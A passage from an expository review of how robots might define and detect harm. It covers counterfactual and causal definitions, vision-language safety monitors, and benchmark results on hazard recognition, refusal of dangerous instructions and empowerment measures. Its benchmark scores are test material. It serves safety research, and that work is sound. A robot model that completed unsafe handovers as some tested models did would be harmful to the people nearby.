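*U* measures how well off the person is, and *Y*_ā is the outcome that would have followed the default action. The sum runs over every outcome *y*′ that the default action might have led to. The probability depends on *y* because what happened to this patient is evidence about what would have happened to her under the default. The "max" sets the harm to zero when she would have been no better off under the default, so gains count separately as benefit and cannot cancel losses.

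Before acting, the robot does not know *y*, so it averages over the outcomes it expects:

E[*h* | *a*, *x*] = Σ P(*y* | *a*, *x*) · *h*(*a*, *x*, *y*)

Here the sum runs over *y*.

The main example Richens and colleagues use is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. They assume that three independent traits determine each patient's outcome: whether she would recover untreated (50 percent of patients), whether she is resistant to treatment 1 (40 percent) and whether she is allergic to treatment 2 (20 percent).

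Under treatment 1, a patient dies only if she would not recover untreated and is also resistant, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Under treatment 2, she dies only if she is allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. So 80 percent of patients recover under either treatment. The table divides 100 patients by what would have happened to them without treatment.

| Untreated outcome and actual outcome | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
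|---|---|---|
| Would have lived, and lives | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died, but lives | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died, and dies | 20 | 10 |
| Would have lived, but dies | 0 | 10 |

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is the share of patients in the bottom row, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefit is the share in the second row, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so a program that compared only recovery rates would rank them equally. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

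To make a program share this preference, they subtract a penalty from the measure of wellbeing:

*V* = *U* − *λh*

With any *λ* above zero, treatment 1 ranks higher. The larger *λ* is, the more benefit is needed to outweigh a given amount of harm.

A robot that steadies patients could face a similar choice. Suppose a gentle method fails to stop some falls, while a firm grab stops more of them but sometimes pulls over a person who would have kept her balance. If the same number of patients fall with either method, a count of falls would not show that the grab caused some of them.

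Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to a published model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. In the model, average symptoms improved most at 19.3 milligrams a day. Somewhat lower doses reduced the expected harm by as much as 90 percent and the improvement by only 2 percent. Harm here means having worse symptoms than without the drug, and does not include side effects. The figures depend on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have fared without the drug.

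### When conditions change

Giving deaths after treatment 2 a larger penalty than deaths after treatment 1 would avoid counterfactuals, but it works for the patients in the table and can fail for others. Suppose the program moves to a hospital where everyone who dies after treatment 2 would have died anyway, while half of those who die after treatment 1 would have lived. Both recovery rates are still 80 percent, but the penalty makes the program choose treatment 1, which is now the harmful one. Retraining the program on the new hospital's records would not help, because its objective depends only on which treatment a patient had and whether she died.

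Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as a penalty on contact force does. For every factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions after which maximising the objective can lead to needless harm. Harm is needless in this sense if another action would leave the person at least as well off on average with less expected harm.

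The proof assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default and that, for any two of these actions, the best outcome of one is better for the person than the worst outcome of the other. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

The objective with the harm penalty does not have this weakness under any change of conditions, but only because the program is assumed to have the correct causal model of the new conditions. The theorem shows that a damaging change exists for each factual objective, but not that such changes are common or that the extra harm would be large. The theorem is a good reason to recheck a robot's objective when the robot moves from a factory to a nursing home, but a force penalty may still work well in both.

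### Harm by omission and the choice of baseline

The formula can't be applied until someone chooses the default action. Richens and colleagues use variations on the same disease to show how this choice changes the amount of harm. If the default is no treatment, a patient who gets treatment 1 and dies has suffered no harm. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the natural default is treatment 1. According to the table, 30 of the 50 patients who die untreated would have lived with treatment 1, so the expected harm of doing nothing is 0.3. For a passer-by with no duty to treat anyone, the default is doing nothing, so the harm of doing nothing is zero.

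On this approach, an omission counts as harm only when someone had a duty to act, and the duty comes from outside the formula. If a nursing home bought a robot to catch residents who stumble, failing to catch one would be harm. A delivery robot that rolled past the same fall would have failed to help, but would not have done harm.

Deng describes an early attempt to have a robot learn such duties from people. Susan and Michael Anderson programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, letting her skip a dose could cause harm, while insisting would override her wishes. The Andersons gave the robot cases that bioethicists had already resolved, and learning software looked for patterns in them that could guide the robot in new cases.

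For a physical robot, "do nothing" is often a poor default. A robot holding a patient above a bed cannot simply stop. Its default might be to finish the lift the way a competent nurse would, but someone has to specify what that involves. A manufacturer could also abuse the choice of default by comparing its care robot with no care at all, so that very little the robot does counts as harm.

The comparison can also miss harm if it starts too late. Suppose a robot spills water on the floor, and a minute later catches a woman who slips on it. Judged on its own, the catch is a benefit because she would otherwise have fallen, even though the robot's spill made her slip. Richens and colleagues mostly consider single actions, but say that others could extend their definitions to sequences of actions.

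### When something else would have caused the same injury

Suppose a robot arm breaks a worker's wrist an instant before a falling crate would have broken it. The wrist would have been broken just as badly without the robot, so the simple comparison gives zero harm. If the crate had only a 90 percent chance of hitting him, the same comparison would give a tenth of the harm of a broken wrist. A robot that planned this way could treat injuring people who are already in danger as acceptable.

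Philosophers call this problem pre-emption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. The heart attack seems to have harmed him, even though he would have died a millisecond later without it.

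Their solution uses a definition of actual causation, which is meant to identify what caused a particular event. To test whether the heart attack caused Batman's death, they remove the heart attack but may keep other facts as they were, such as the fact that the cannonball did not kill him because he was already dead when it arrived. With no heart attack and no killing by cannonball, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

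They also replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person's wellbeing ends up below the default.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is also "strict" if the alternative would not actually have led to something worse. Batman could expect to be alive, so the heart attack harmed him.

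The default also separates harming someone from failing to help them. In another example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so he is no worse off than the default and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and keeping the clubs would harm him.

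Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to an automated car that is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. The car's software allows drivers 10 seconds to take over, so instead of alerting Bob, the driver, it steers into the safety fence, which injures him much less than the collision would have. If the only options were the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says he could have avoided both the fence and the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the alert counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had.

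Richens and colleagues can also get the intuitive answer in cases of pre-emption by calculating harm along only some causal paths, leaving out the robot's effect on the other threat. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has explained how to choose the paths, so a modeller could pick the ones that give the desired answer.

In reply, Richens and colleagues compare two cases. In one, a thief takes one of Bob's two dollars, which stops a better thief from taking both. In the other, a marksman who cannot stop a torturer shoots the victim, who dies quickly instead of slowly. The same equations describe both cases, but people tend to say that the thief harmed Bob and the marksman did not harm the victim. Richens and colleagues conclude that no single formula can give both answers, and that modellers have to say which kind of harm they mean.

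They also give a counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But if the first sniper's failure to shoot stays fixed, as the cannonball did, a rescue would have saved him. The definition therefore counts the officer as having harmed the soldier, which seems wrong.

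The definition of Beckers and colleagues also takes more computation, because a program must search through the alternatives and the facts that might stay fixed. They expect real cases to involve few enough variables that a program can check every possibility. This is plausible for an accident investigation, but much less so for a controller that chooses among continuous movements many times a second.

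For planning, a designer could avoid needing a full theory of causation by ignoring other threats when calculating the harm from the robot's own blow. The broken wrist would then count in full. Rescues would need an exception, because pulling a drowning woman out by the arm may break the arm but still leaves her better off.

### Should designers abandon the concept?

Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, concluded in 2012 that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace with better-behaved notions. The drowning soldier and the two thieves suggest that he has a point, since each definition that handles one case seems to have difficulty with another.

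Richens and colleagues answer that many of the puzzles come from leaving out the comparison. The question "Was this treatment effective?" also has no answer until someone says what the treatment is being compared with, yet doctors still use the word "effective". Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can trace their disagreements about a case to different defaults. If a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain, for example, people may disagree about whether the doctor harmed the patient because they disagree about what the patient could expect.

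A robot designer can accept much of Bradley's criticism and still define harm by comparison with an alternative. The designer could replace the single number for harm with a separate number for each comparison, such as "more injured than if the robot had not been there" or "worse off than with a competent nurse". The drawback is that these numbers may conflict.

### What the robot would still have to know

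Each of these comparisons requires predicting something that did not happen. Nobody can both treat a patient and leave her untreated, so even a perfect clinical trial would not show which patients belong in which row of the table. It would show only that half of untreated patients recover and that 80 percent recover with either treatment. At most 20 in 100 die after a treatment, so the harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The figures of 0 and 0.1 come from the assumptions about resistance and allergy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a known causal model, and say that an upper bound on the harm can still be calculated without one.

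A robot has an advantage over a doctor in comparing alternatives when the outcome depends on mechanics. If it knows a falling person's position and speed, it can simulate the fall with and without its own intervention, much as Winfield's robot did. The prediction will be much less reliable if it depends on whether the person would have caught a handrail.

An inspector who checks a robot from outside has a similar problem. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how much an observer can learn about the harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause. They assume that the system chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best, that the model correctly predicts the results of each decision, and that the observer has seen the results of every decision. Even then, the observed behaviour only narrows the range of harm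 that the system's model could assign to a decision.

In the treatment example, two robots could give the same treatment to the same patients with the same results, even if one robot's model attributes all the deaths to the disease and the other's attributes half of them to the treatment. An inspector could not see this difference by watching them work, but it could lead the robots to choose differently when conditions change. To find out how much harm a robot's model predicts it will cause, and of what kind, the inspector therefore has to examine the causal model as well as the robot's record.

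The other thing missing is *U*, the measure of how well off a person is. In the treatment example it is 1 for life and 0 for death, but a household robot would have to compare a bruised arm with a fall, or a minute of pain with a stiff shoulder. The injury scales and pain limits of the earlier positions could supply some of these values, so the comparative account needs them even though under that account none of them is harm in itself.

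Whether an action counts as harm also depends on whose values are used to compare the outcomes. Richens and colleagues use the preferences of the person affected. Beckers and colleagues usually do the same but allow exceptions, such as using a parent's values to judge whether refusing a child ice cream is harm. A robot that helps a man with dementia to wash may have to choose between his present wishes and his daughter's view of what is good for him, which may lead to opposite conclusions about whether it has harmed him.

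## Harm as danger recognised by trained vision and language models

To compare outcomes, a robot needs to be told which ones are bad for people. A designer can list some of them, but accidents are too varied to list them all. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* describes a scenario, based on a real hospital case, in which a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Nothing has struck him and he isn't in pain, so a robot tidying the room would detect no force above its limit and no cry. Handing a cup of hot coffee to a small child is also dangerous, although the arm makes almost the same movement when it hands one to an adult to help them.

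The fifth position treats harm as the danger that a trained model recognises in a scene. Vision-language models learn from very large collections of text and images, which contain a lot of ordinary knowledge about accidents. Sermanet and colleagues give examples of rules such a model might already follow: keep soft toys off hot stoves, don't serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, and don't point a knife at anyone. There are too many rules like these to write them all down, though each is easy to state.

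This approach covers poisoning, burns and choking, which limits on speed and force leave out, and it can work before any contact. But because nobody has to define harm, it is hard to say exactly what the model is detecting. Sermanet and colleagues mainly ask models whether an action is "undesirable", a word chosen because it covers people's preferences as well as injuries. A robot that measured harm this way might treat rudeness and a scald as the same kind of problem.

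### How a model enters a robot

A model can check a step that the robot's planner proposes and accept or reject it before the robot moves. In one example from Sermanet and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the instruction "leave the kitchen" because the stove was still on. It cited the rule the instruction broke and suggested turning off the stove first. The model can take several seconds to answer because the robot is not moving yet.

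A model can also act as a monitor that watches the camera images while the robot works and can stop the robot. The monitor has to be fast and avoid false alarms.

A model can also supply a risk map by rating how dangerous the objects in a scene are to one another. The planner then steers further from the combinations rated more dangerous.

In some newer robots, a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces the arm's movements directly, with no separate adviser or monitor. What the model has learned about danger can then prevent harm only by affecting those movements.

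### Rules written from injury reports

Sermanet and colleagues used models both to write safety rules and to apply them. They started from hospital injury reports and from photographs taken by robots and people doing everyday tasks. For each photograph, a model suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then gave the robot a role and wrote several good and bad instructions, along with rules against the bad ones. The role matters because picking up a chainsaw may be reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

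The team assembled the rules into "constitutions", plain-English lists placed at the start of a model's instructions. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3 percent of the time, more often than with no rules or with rules written by people. Automatic amendment, the procedure that softened the First Law, raised agreement for one generated constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

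A nursing home's staff can read a written constitution, object to a rule and change it, which they cannot do with the millions of numbers inside a model. Its length is a compromise. A short, general constitution relies on the underlying model's good judgement, while Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, detailed one held up better when someone had tampered with the model.

The method's main weakness is that models generated the scenes, instructions and rules, so a danger the models miss may be absent from all three. People supplied 1,140 labels for the 2,273 test instructions and none for the 2.9 million training instructions.

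### ASIMOV-2.0

The successor to this benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, has more human checking and tests models on three kinds of material. A model again wrote the scenarios, but it then revised them using criticism from a second model.

The text part has 319 scenarios based on injury reports. Five people answered four multiple-choice questions about each scenario, and the Google DeepMind team dropped those on which the five disagreed too much. The questions cover the most likely injury, how severe it would be, how a proposed action would change the risk, and how severe the likely injury would be after the action. In the pill scenario, the proposed action is to point at the child and tell his grandmother what is in his mouth.

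The video part has 287 computer-generated clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long. Of these, 94 show a realistic injury and 193 show something that might be mistaken for one. Five people labelled each clip and marked the last moment when intervening would still be useful. The set includes only clips on which at least 60 percent of the labellers agreed and the standard deviation of their marked times was below one second.

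The third part has 164 images, each paired with a physical limit on the robot. For example, the robot may lift at most 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the model has to point to the objects the robot can safely pick up. People drew boxes around the objects that would break the limit, and a single point inside one of these boxes counts as a violation.

The team tested the models available in September 2025. On text, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury correctly in 92.3 percent of scenarios on average, and predicted whether it would be highly severe with 88.7 percent accuracy. These results show that the models encode a lot of information about accidents, but the scores are a poor measure of false alarms, because people judged that only 6 of the 319 scenarios involved no injury.

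The scores were lower on questions about actions. The top models correctly judged an action's effect on the risk 74 percent of the time, and the severity afterwards 66 percent of the time. A robot has to choose between actions, so it needs these answers more than the name of the injury.

Accuracy also fell when the models had to find the danger in a video rather than in text. The drop was 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 percent for GPT-5, and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have had an advantage because Google's models generated both the scenarios and the clips. Gemini's estimates of the last moment to intervene were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and within half a second of the human answer in 56 percent of clips. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 38 centimetres in 0.75 seconds.

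The models did worst on the robot's physical limits, with violation rates from 38.6 to 75 percent. Not all of these errors would hurt someone. The largest group of images, 37 of the 164, concerns the shape and type of the gripper, and a bad grip on a cup usually breaks only the cup, though one on a heavy box could break someone's foot.

Newer models have since replaced those tested. Some of the tests published in 2026 include newer models, but they use different tasks, so they do not show how much scores on ASIMOV-2.0 have changed.

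### Seeing a collision

The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained to reason about physical space. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested them on TouchSafeBench, a benchmark of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a four-legged robot with an arm shares a home with a person. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers do not depend on human opinion.

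Each clip consists of images from three moments. In the first task, the model classifies the robot as touching nothing, touching furniture or another part of the scene, or touching the person. In the second, it predicts whether either kind of collision is about to happen, usually within a second. Some clips show near misses, in which the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the person without touching anyone.

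Wang and colleagues score the answers with macro-F1. For each type of answer, F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the model's answers of that type that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the true cases it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the three types of answer. A model that flags everything as dangerous has high recall but poor precision, so it scores badly.

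Among the models, GPT-5.5 with images from four cameras scored highest at recognising collisions, with 56.2 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at early warning, with 51.2 percent. An expert who looked at the same kind of evidence scored 74.1 percent at recognising collisions and 75.3 percent at early warning. With all four cameras, GPT-5.5 raised an alarm in 74 percent of near misses, compared with 22 percent for the expert.

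The models were better at detecting a person than at locating the robot's own body. Averaged over all the conditions, they recognised 39 percent of collisions with the person and only 21.5 percent of collisions with the scene. When a collision with furniture was coming, about half of their errors were warnings about the person instead. Gemini Robotics-ER raised far fewer false alarms than the other two but did not have a higher macro-F1, so its extra training seems to have made it less likely to warn of a collision but no better at detecting contact.

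The problem also appeared outside simulation, when Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 real recordings of a mobile robot among walking people and asked whether the robot was within a metre of anyone. It was right 52 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing would be. Its answers nearly always matched its own estimates of distance and movement, but those estimates were inaccurate. In this task, their correlation with the measured values was only 0.24.

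The collision task is harder than the one a real robot would face, because the models had no data from the robot's joints or force sensors. An arm that has hit a table can usually detect the collision from the load on its motors. The human score also comes from a single expert. The results for early warning are more worrying, because vision is meant to help before contact, when there is no force to measure.

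### Warning at the right time

Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, studied timing in more detail. They collected 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous, some from a physics simulator and some from a video generator. In each video, people marked when the robot visibly began heading towards the danger, when the accident became unavoidable, and when the damage occurred. The deadline for a warning is 200 milliseconds before the accident becomes unavoidable. The table shows when the models raised the alarm, as a percentage of all videos.

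| System | Before the danger began | In time | After the deadline, before impact | No alarm before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38 | 14 | 19 | 29 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54 | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| HD-Guard | 25 | 15 | 28 | 32 |

Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 94 percent of the videos as dangerous at some point, but in two thirds of all the videos its alarm came before there was anything to warn about. InternVL3.5-8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, had the best overall score but gave a timely warning in fewer than a quarter of the videos. Every video contains a hazard, so the test cannot measure how often a model would interrupt an hour of safe housework.

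Pu and colleagues' own system, HD-Guard, combines two models. A small, fast model sorts incoming images into green, yellow and red. Red stops the robot at once, and yellow sends the most recent images to a larger model, which reasons about them while the small model keeps sorting new ones. HD-Guard raised fewer premature alarms than the models in the table and scored 38 percent higher overall than its fast model alone.

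The system still took 3.1 seconds on average to respond, although Pu and colleagues note that hazards in moving scenes typically unfold within one second. They argue that its tendency to raise alarms about 2.4 seconds early offsets most of the delay. That may be true on average, but a fixed lead cannot help when a child suddenly runs into the robot's path.

### The same movement, safe and unsafe

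A robot that fails to hand a knife to a baby may have recognised the danger or just dropped the knife. To tell these apart, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, built pairs of safe and unsafe tasks that need almost the same movement. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into either a harmless slot or an electrical socket. In another, it hands a baby either a toy or a knife. If a robot can do the safe task and also does the unsafe one, clumsiness cannot explain the result.

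Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models on demonstrations of safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at unsafe ones. By the end of training, one model, π₀, completed 36 percent of the safe tasks and 33 percent of the unsafe ones in simulation. In 61 percent of the unsafe trials, it reached a position from which the harmful outcome was imminent, so counting only completed accidents would have understated the danger.

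The team repeated the test on a real arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby and an operator ready to stop the robot. The arm completed 46.0 percent of the safe tasks and 39.6 percent of the unsafe ones. For the baby, the figures were 89 and 82 percent.

The team tried two remedies. In one, a separate vision-language model acted as a monitor and could make the arm hold still. It caught 93 percent of the unsafe tasks that threatened people directly, but also stopped 22 percent of the matching safe ones. It caught 73 percent of the chemical hazards, such as mixing cleaning products, and all of the fire and electrical hazards.

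The other remedy added demonstrations in which the robot starts an unsafe task and then returns to its resting position. With these, the real arm completed 0.4 percent of the unsafe tasks and did about as well as before on the safe ones. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs of tasks whose safe and unsafe versions look and sound alike, such as handing things to a baby.

*HazardArena* deals with dangerous instructions, but a robot can also hurt someone while carrying out a harmless one. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both, using 75 simulated tasks in five groups: grasping objects by a safe part, working with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding a hand that is holding something, and refusing dangerous instructions. In the first four groups, any breach of a safety limit ends the trial and counts as a failure.

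Cui and colleagues trained eight vision-language-action models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The best, π₀.₅, succeeded in 83 to 89 percent of trials when working with a person, but only 51 to 59 percent when it had to steer around a hand. Collisions accounted for a minority of the failures. In the hardest version of the hand task, with unfamiliar objects and postures, π₀.₅ hit something in 10 percent of trials and failed in almost 40 percent for other reasons. The models often hesitated until time ran out, got the arm stuck or picked up the wrong object. A conventional motion planner given the exact position of everything had no collisions and succeeded in 87 percent of trials.

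For the fifth group, two other models judged from an image and an instruction whether the action was safe. RoboBrain 2.0 refused 80 percent of openly malicious instructions, 40 percent of those where the danger depended on physics, and 20 percent of those that hid the danger in innocent wording. RynnBrain, which reasons step by step, refused 56, 72 and 36 percent of the same three kinds. Malicious instructions are the easiest for a designer to foresee, but a household robot will probably receive far more of the other two kinds, from people who have not noticed the danger.

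### Working out a risk map

A planner can use a model's knowledge without asking it to judge distances. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, combine a language model's general knowledge with videos of how people handle objects. (This is a different group from the one behind *HazardArena*.)

The language model rated about 60,000 pairs of objects from 1 (unsafe together) to 5 (safe together). Each rating gives a prior *P*, an initial estimate of the probability that the pair is safe at any distance. The team also used seven short videos of a person carrying one object past another. For each pair in the videos, they measured the distance throughout the movement and calculated *F*(*d*), the share of the time that the objects were closer than *d*. A small neural network learned to predict *F* for other pairs from their appearance.

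The method first makes the prior less pessimistic as the distance *d*, in metres, grows:

*P*′ = 1 − e^(−0.5*d*) (1 − *P*)

It then multiplies the two parts to get what the team calls viability:

*v*(*d*) = *F*(*d*) · *P*′

Low viability means high risk. In its robot experiments, the team kept objects far enough apart for *v* to be at least 0.1.

Suppose a robot is carrying a knife past someone's hand. The numbers here are invented to show the calculation. Let the prior be 0.2, and suppose people keep a knife within 10 centimetres of a hand 5 percent of the time and within 30 centimetres 40 percent of the time. At 10 centimetres,

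*P*′ = 1 − 0.951 × 0.8 = 0.24, so *v* = 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012

which is well below 0.1. At 30 centimetres,

*P*′ = 1 − 0.861 × 0.8 = 0.31, so *v* = 0.40 × 0.31 = 0.12

which is just above it. The planner would therefore keep the knife somewhat less than 30 centimetres away. For a wooden spoon with a prior of 0.9 that people keep within 10 centimetres of a hand 30 percent of the time, the viability at 10 centimetres is already 0.27, and the robot may pass that close.

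The multiplication comes from Bayes' rule, which would also divide by how often the objects are within that distance, safely or not. Estimating that frequency would require examples of unsafe behaviour. Chen and colleagues leave it out, assuming it is the same whichever objects are involved. As a result, *v* can rank situations by risk but is not the probability that someone will get hurt.

In 16 experiments with a robot arm, 14 people rated the paths for riskiness. The risk map's paths got the top rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for paths steered by a person and 13 and 14 for two learned controllers. But the raters judged only how risky a path looked, and the experiments used objects on a table, not people's hands. The method also treats the distance people keep between objects as a sign of danger, although they may keep a large box far from a lamp because the box is bulky.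 It gives a pair of objects the same rating whichever way they face, so a knife's rating doesn't depend on whether the blade or the handle points towards the person.

### Naming a danger and acting on it

The main objection to this position is that recognising a danger in words is different from finding it in a scene and responding in time. The monitor in *HazardArena* caught 92 percent of the unsafe tasks when given only the written instruction, but 24 percent when given only the image. Much of what looks like visual judgement in such tests may come from words in the instruction, such as "knife".

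A model can recognise a danger and still give an unsafe answer. One image in ASIMOV-2.0 shows a climbing rope that glows and smokes from friction. The robot must not touch anything hot, and the model has to point to the objects that are safe to touch. A Gemini model for robots correctly described the rope as extremely hot, but its reasoning then strayed from the question and it pointed to the hot section.

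On the images with physical limits, models broke fewer limits when they could write out more reasoning before answering, and the smaller models improved most. However, raising the reasoning effort from medium to high did not reliably help the GPT models. Reasoning also takes time, so it is practical for a model used as an adviser but usually not for one used as a monitor.

Further training may help more. ASIMOV-2.0 trained the same Gemini model on just 200 images, with reasoning that listed every object, marked each as allowed or forbidden, and only then gave an answer. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models tested, used reasoning half as long, and handled the rope correctly. The refusal demonstrations in *HazardArena* had an even larger effect.

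These gains come from tests that closely resemble the training. The team made the 200 images with the same procedure as the test images, and *HazardArena*'s refusal demonstrations use the same templates as its tests. The trained model was meant to cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but a designer who can generate examples of a danger has already foreseen it and could have put it on a list. More data of the same kind does not always help much. When Cui and colleagues gave π₀.₅ ten times as many demonstrations per task, its collision rate in the hardest hand task fell from 12.7 to 10.0 percent, or about four fewer collisions in 150 trials.

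On this evidence, the objection is strong against using a current vision-language model as the only monitor of a moving arm, and much weaker against using one as an adviser. Before the robot moves, the model has time to reason, and it can work from the instruction and a list of the objects present, both in text, which it handles best. Depth cameras and a conventional planner can then keep the arm at a distance, as they do with the risk map. But this division of work fails if the dangerous object is missing from the list. To help the toddler, a robot would have to detect a small pill in his mouth before it could use any knowledge about poisoning.

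## Harm as lost ability, or as damage the robot can feel itself

A vision-language model can warn only about dangers it recognises. Two other proposals try to avoid relying on a list of injuries and hazards. One has the robot protect a person's ability to act, whatever might take it away. The other gives the robot damage signals of its own, in the hope that something like pain will make it better at avoiding hurting people.

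### Counting what a person can still do

A broken leg, a locked door and a robot parked in a doorway all leave a person able to do less. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots measure this with "empowerment", a quantity that Polani and two colleagues had introduced in 2005. A person's empowerment is the greatest amount of information that her actions can carry to what she will later perceive. For one step into the future, it is

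*E*(*r*) = max I(*S*ₜ₊₁; *A*ₜ | *r*)

Here *r* is the current state of the world, *A*ₜ is the action she takes now, and *S*ₜ₊₁ is what her senses register one step later. The mutual information I is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what she senses, measured in bits. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what she could do, not on what she is likely to do. To look further ahead, a program replaces the single action with a sequence of actions and uses what her senses register at the end.

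Mutual information equals H(*S*) − H(*S*|*A*), where H measures uncertainty. If every action has one certain result, the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all the results are equally likely, which gives

*E* = log₂ *N*

where *N* is the number of different results she can bring about.

Suppose a woman stands on a floor of square tiles. At each step she can stay put or move one tile north, south, east or west, and she perceives only which tile she is on. The table shows her empowerment over two steps.

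| Situation | Tiles she can reach | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 |
| A robot stands on the next tile | 11 | 3.46 |
| A barrier runs along one side of her tile | 9 | 3.17 |
| A sprained ankle allows one step in the time of two | 5 | 2.32 |
| A robot arm pins her to the spot | 1 | 0 |

The formula treats the sprained ankle and the barrier alike, as a loss of places to go, so the program needs no separate rule that sprains are bad.

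Empowerment also falls when actions stop having reliable results. Someone who can only step left or right has 1 bit of empowerment. If a robot jostles her so that she ends up on the wrong side 11 percent of the time, she has 0.5 bits, although she can still reach both sides.

There is some evidence that people care about empowerment. Salge and Polani cite experiments by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was higher.

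### How a robot would protect the number

For each movement it could make, the robot predicts the resulting state and calculates the person's empowerment in that state. It then picks the movement with the highest value. If a movement could lead to several states, the robot uses the average empowerment across them. On the tiled floor, a robot following this rule would not stand next to the woman, because that would leave her two fewer tiles she could reach.

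Salge and Polani simulated a laser beam that blocked a person's way but could not harm the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and let her past. It was low when the robot stood right beside her, and the robot's exact position made no difference when it was far away. The robot had a reason to block the beam only when she was close enough to cross it.

Salge and Polani also describe a computer game in which Guckelsberger and colleagues controlled a player's companion with a mixture of the player's empowerment, the companion's own, and the influence of one on the other. When enemies threatened both, the companion first saved itself, letting the player take a minor hit, and then killed the enemies. Salge and Polani defend this order because a player may gladly give up one life point to keep a companion. A designer of care robots would want to examine such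 a mixture carefully before using it to decide who gets hit.

*Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, a Scientific American essay by one of the Hertfordshire researchers, adds that a robot that normally avoids pushing people could still push someone out of the way of a falling object. The essay also argues that a protective robot would have a reason not to lock people up for their own safety, because confinement lowers their empowerment.

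### Pain, sedation and the medicine cupboard

This measure can miss brief pain. If a robot pinches the woman on the open floor hard enough to make her scream, then lets go, she can still reach 13 tiles, so by this measure she has not been harmed. Severe pain that lasts may stop her from walking, which would reduce the number of tiles she can reach.

Adding pain to the things she perceives does not help, because the formula counts the different results she can bring about, whether or not they include pain. If the pain continues whatever she does, it is part of all 13 results and the count stays the same. If she can turn it on and off, say by pressing her thumb against a thorn as she walks, there are 26 results and her empowerment rises to 4.70 bits.

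A person's empowerment can also fall without harm. A sedated patient can do nothing during an operation, so her empowerment is zero, though the anaesthetist has not harmed her. A robot that tried to preserve her empowerment but looked only a minute ahead would try to prevent the injection. It would also try to stop a doctor from fitting a plaster cast, and perhaps try to keep people from sleeping.

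Salge and Polani answer cases like these by looking further ahead. They call the time horizon a critical limitation and accept that the method, as it stands, suits short interactions with immediate consequences. The formula allows a longer horizon, and a robot whose horizon extended past the end of the operation would count everything the patient could do after waking up. This deals reasonably well with sedation but not with the pinch, which takes away no ability at any horizon.

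A longer horizon doesn't solve the problem of dangerous options either. Locking the medicine cupboard takes options away from a toddler, and if each action has only one possible result, an extra option can never lower the maximum in the formula. The robot would have to predict what the toddler will probably do with the pills and that his empowerment would vanish afterwards. That requires a model of how toddlers behave and what pills do to them.

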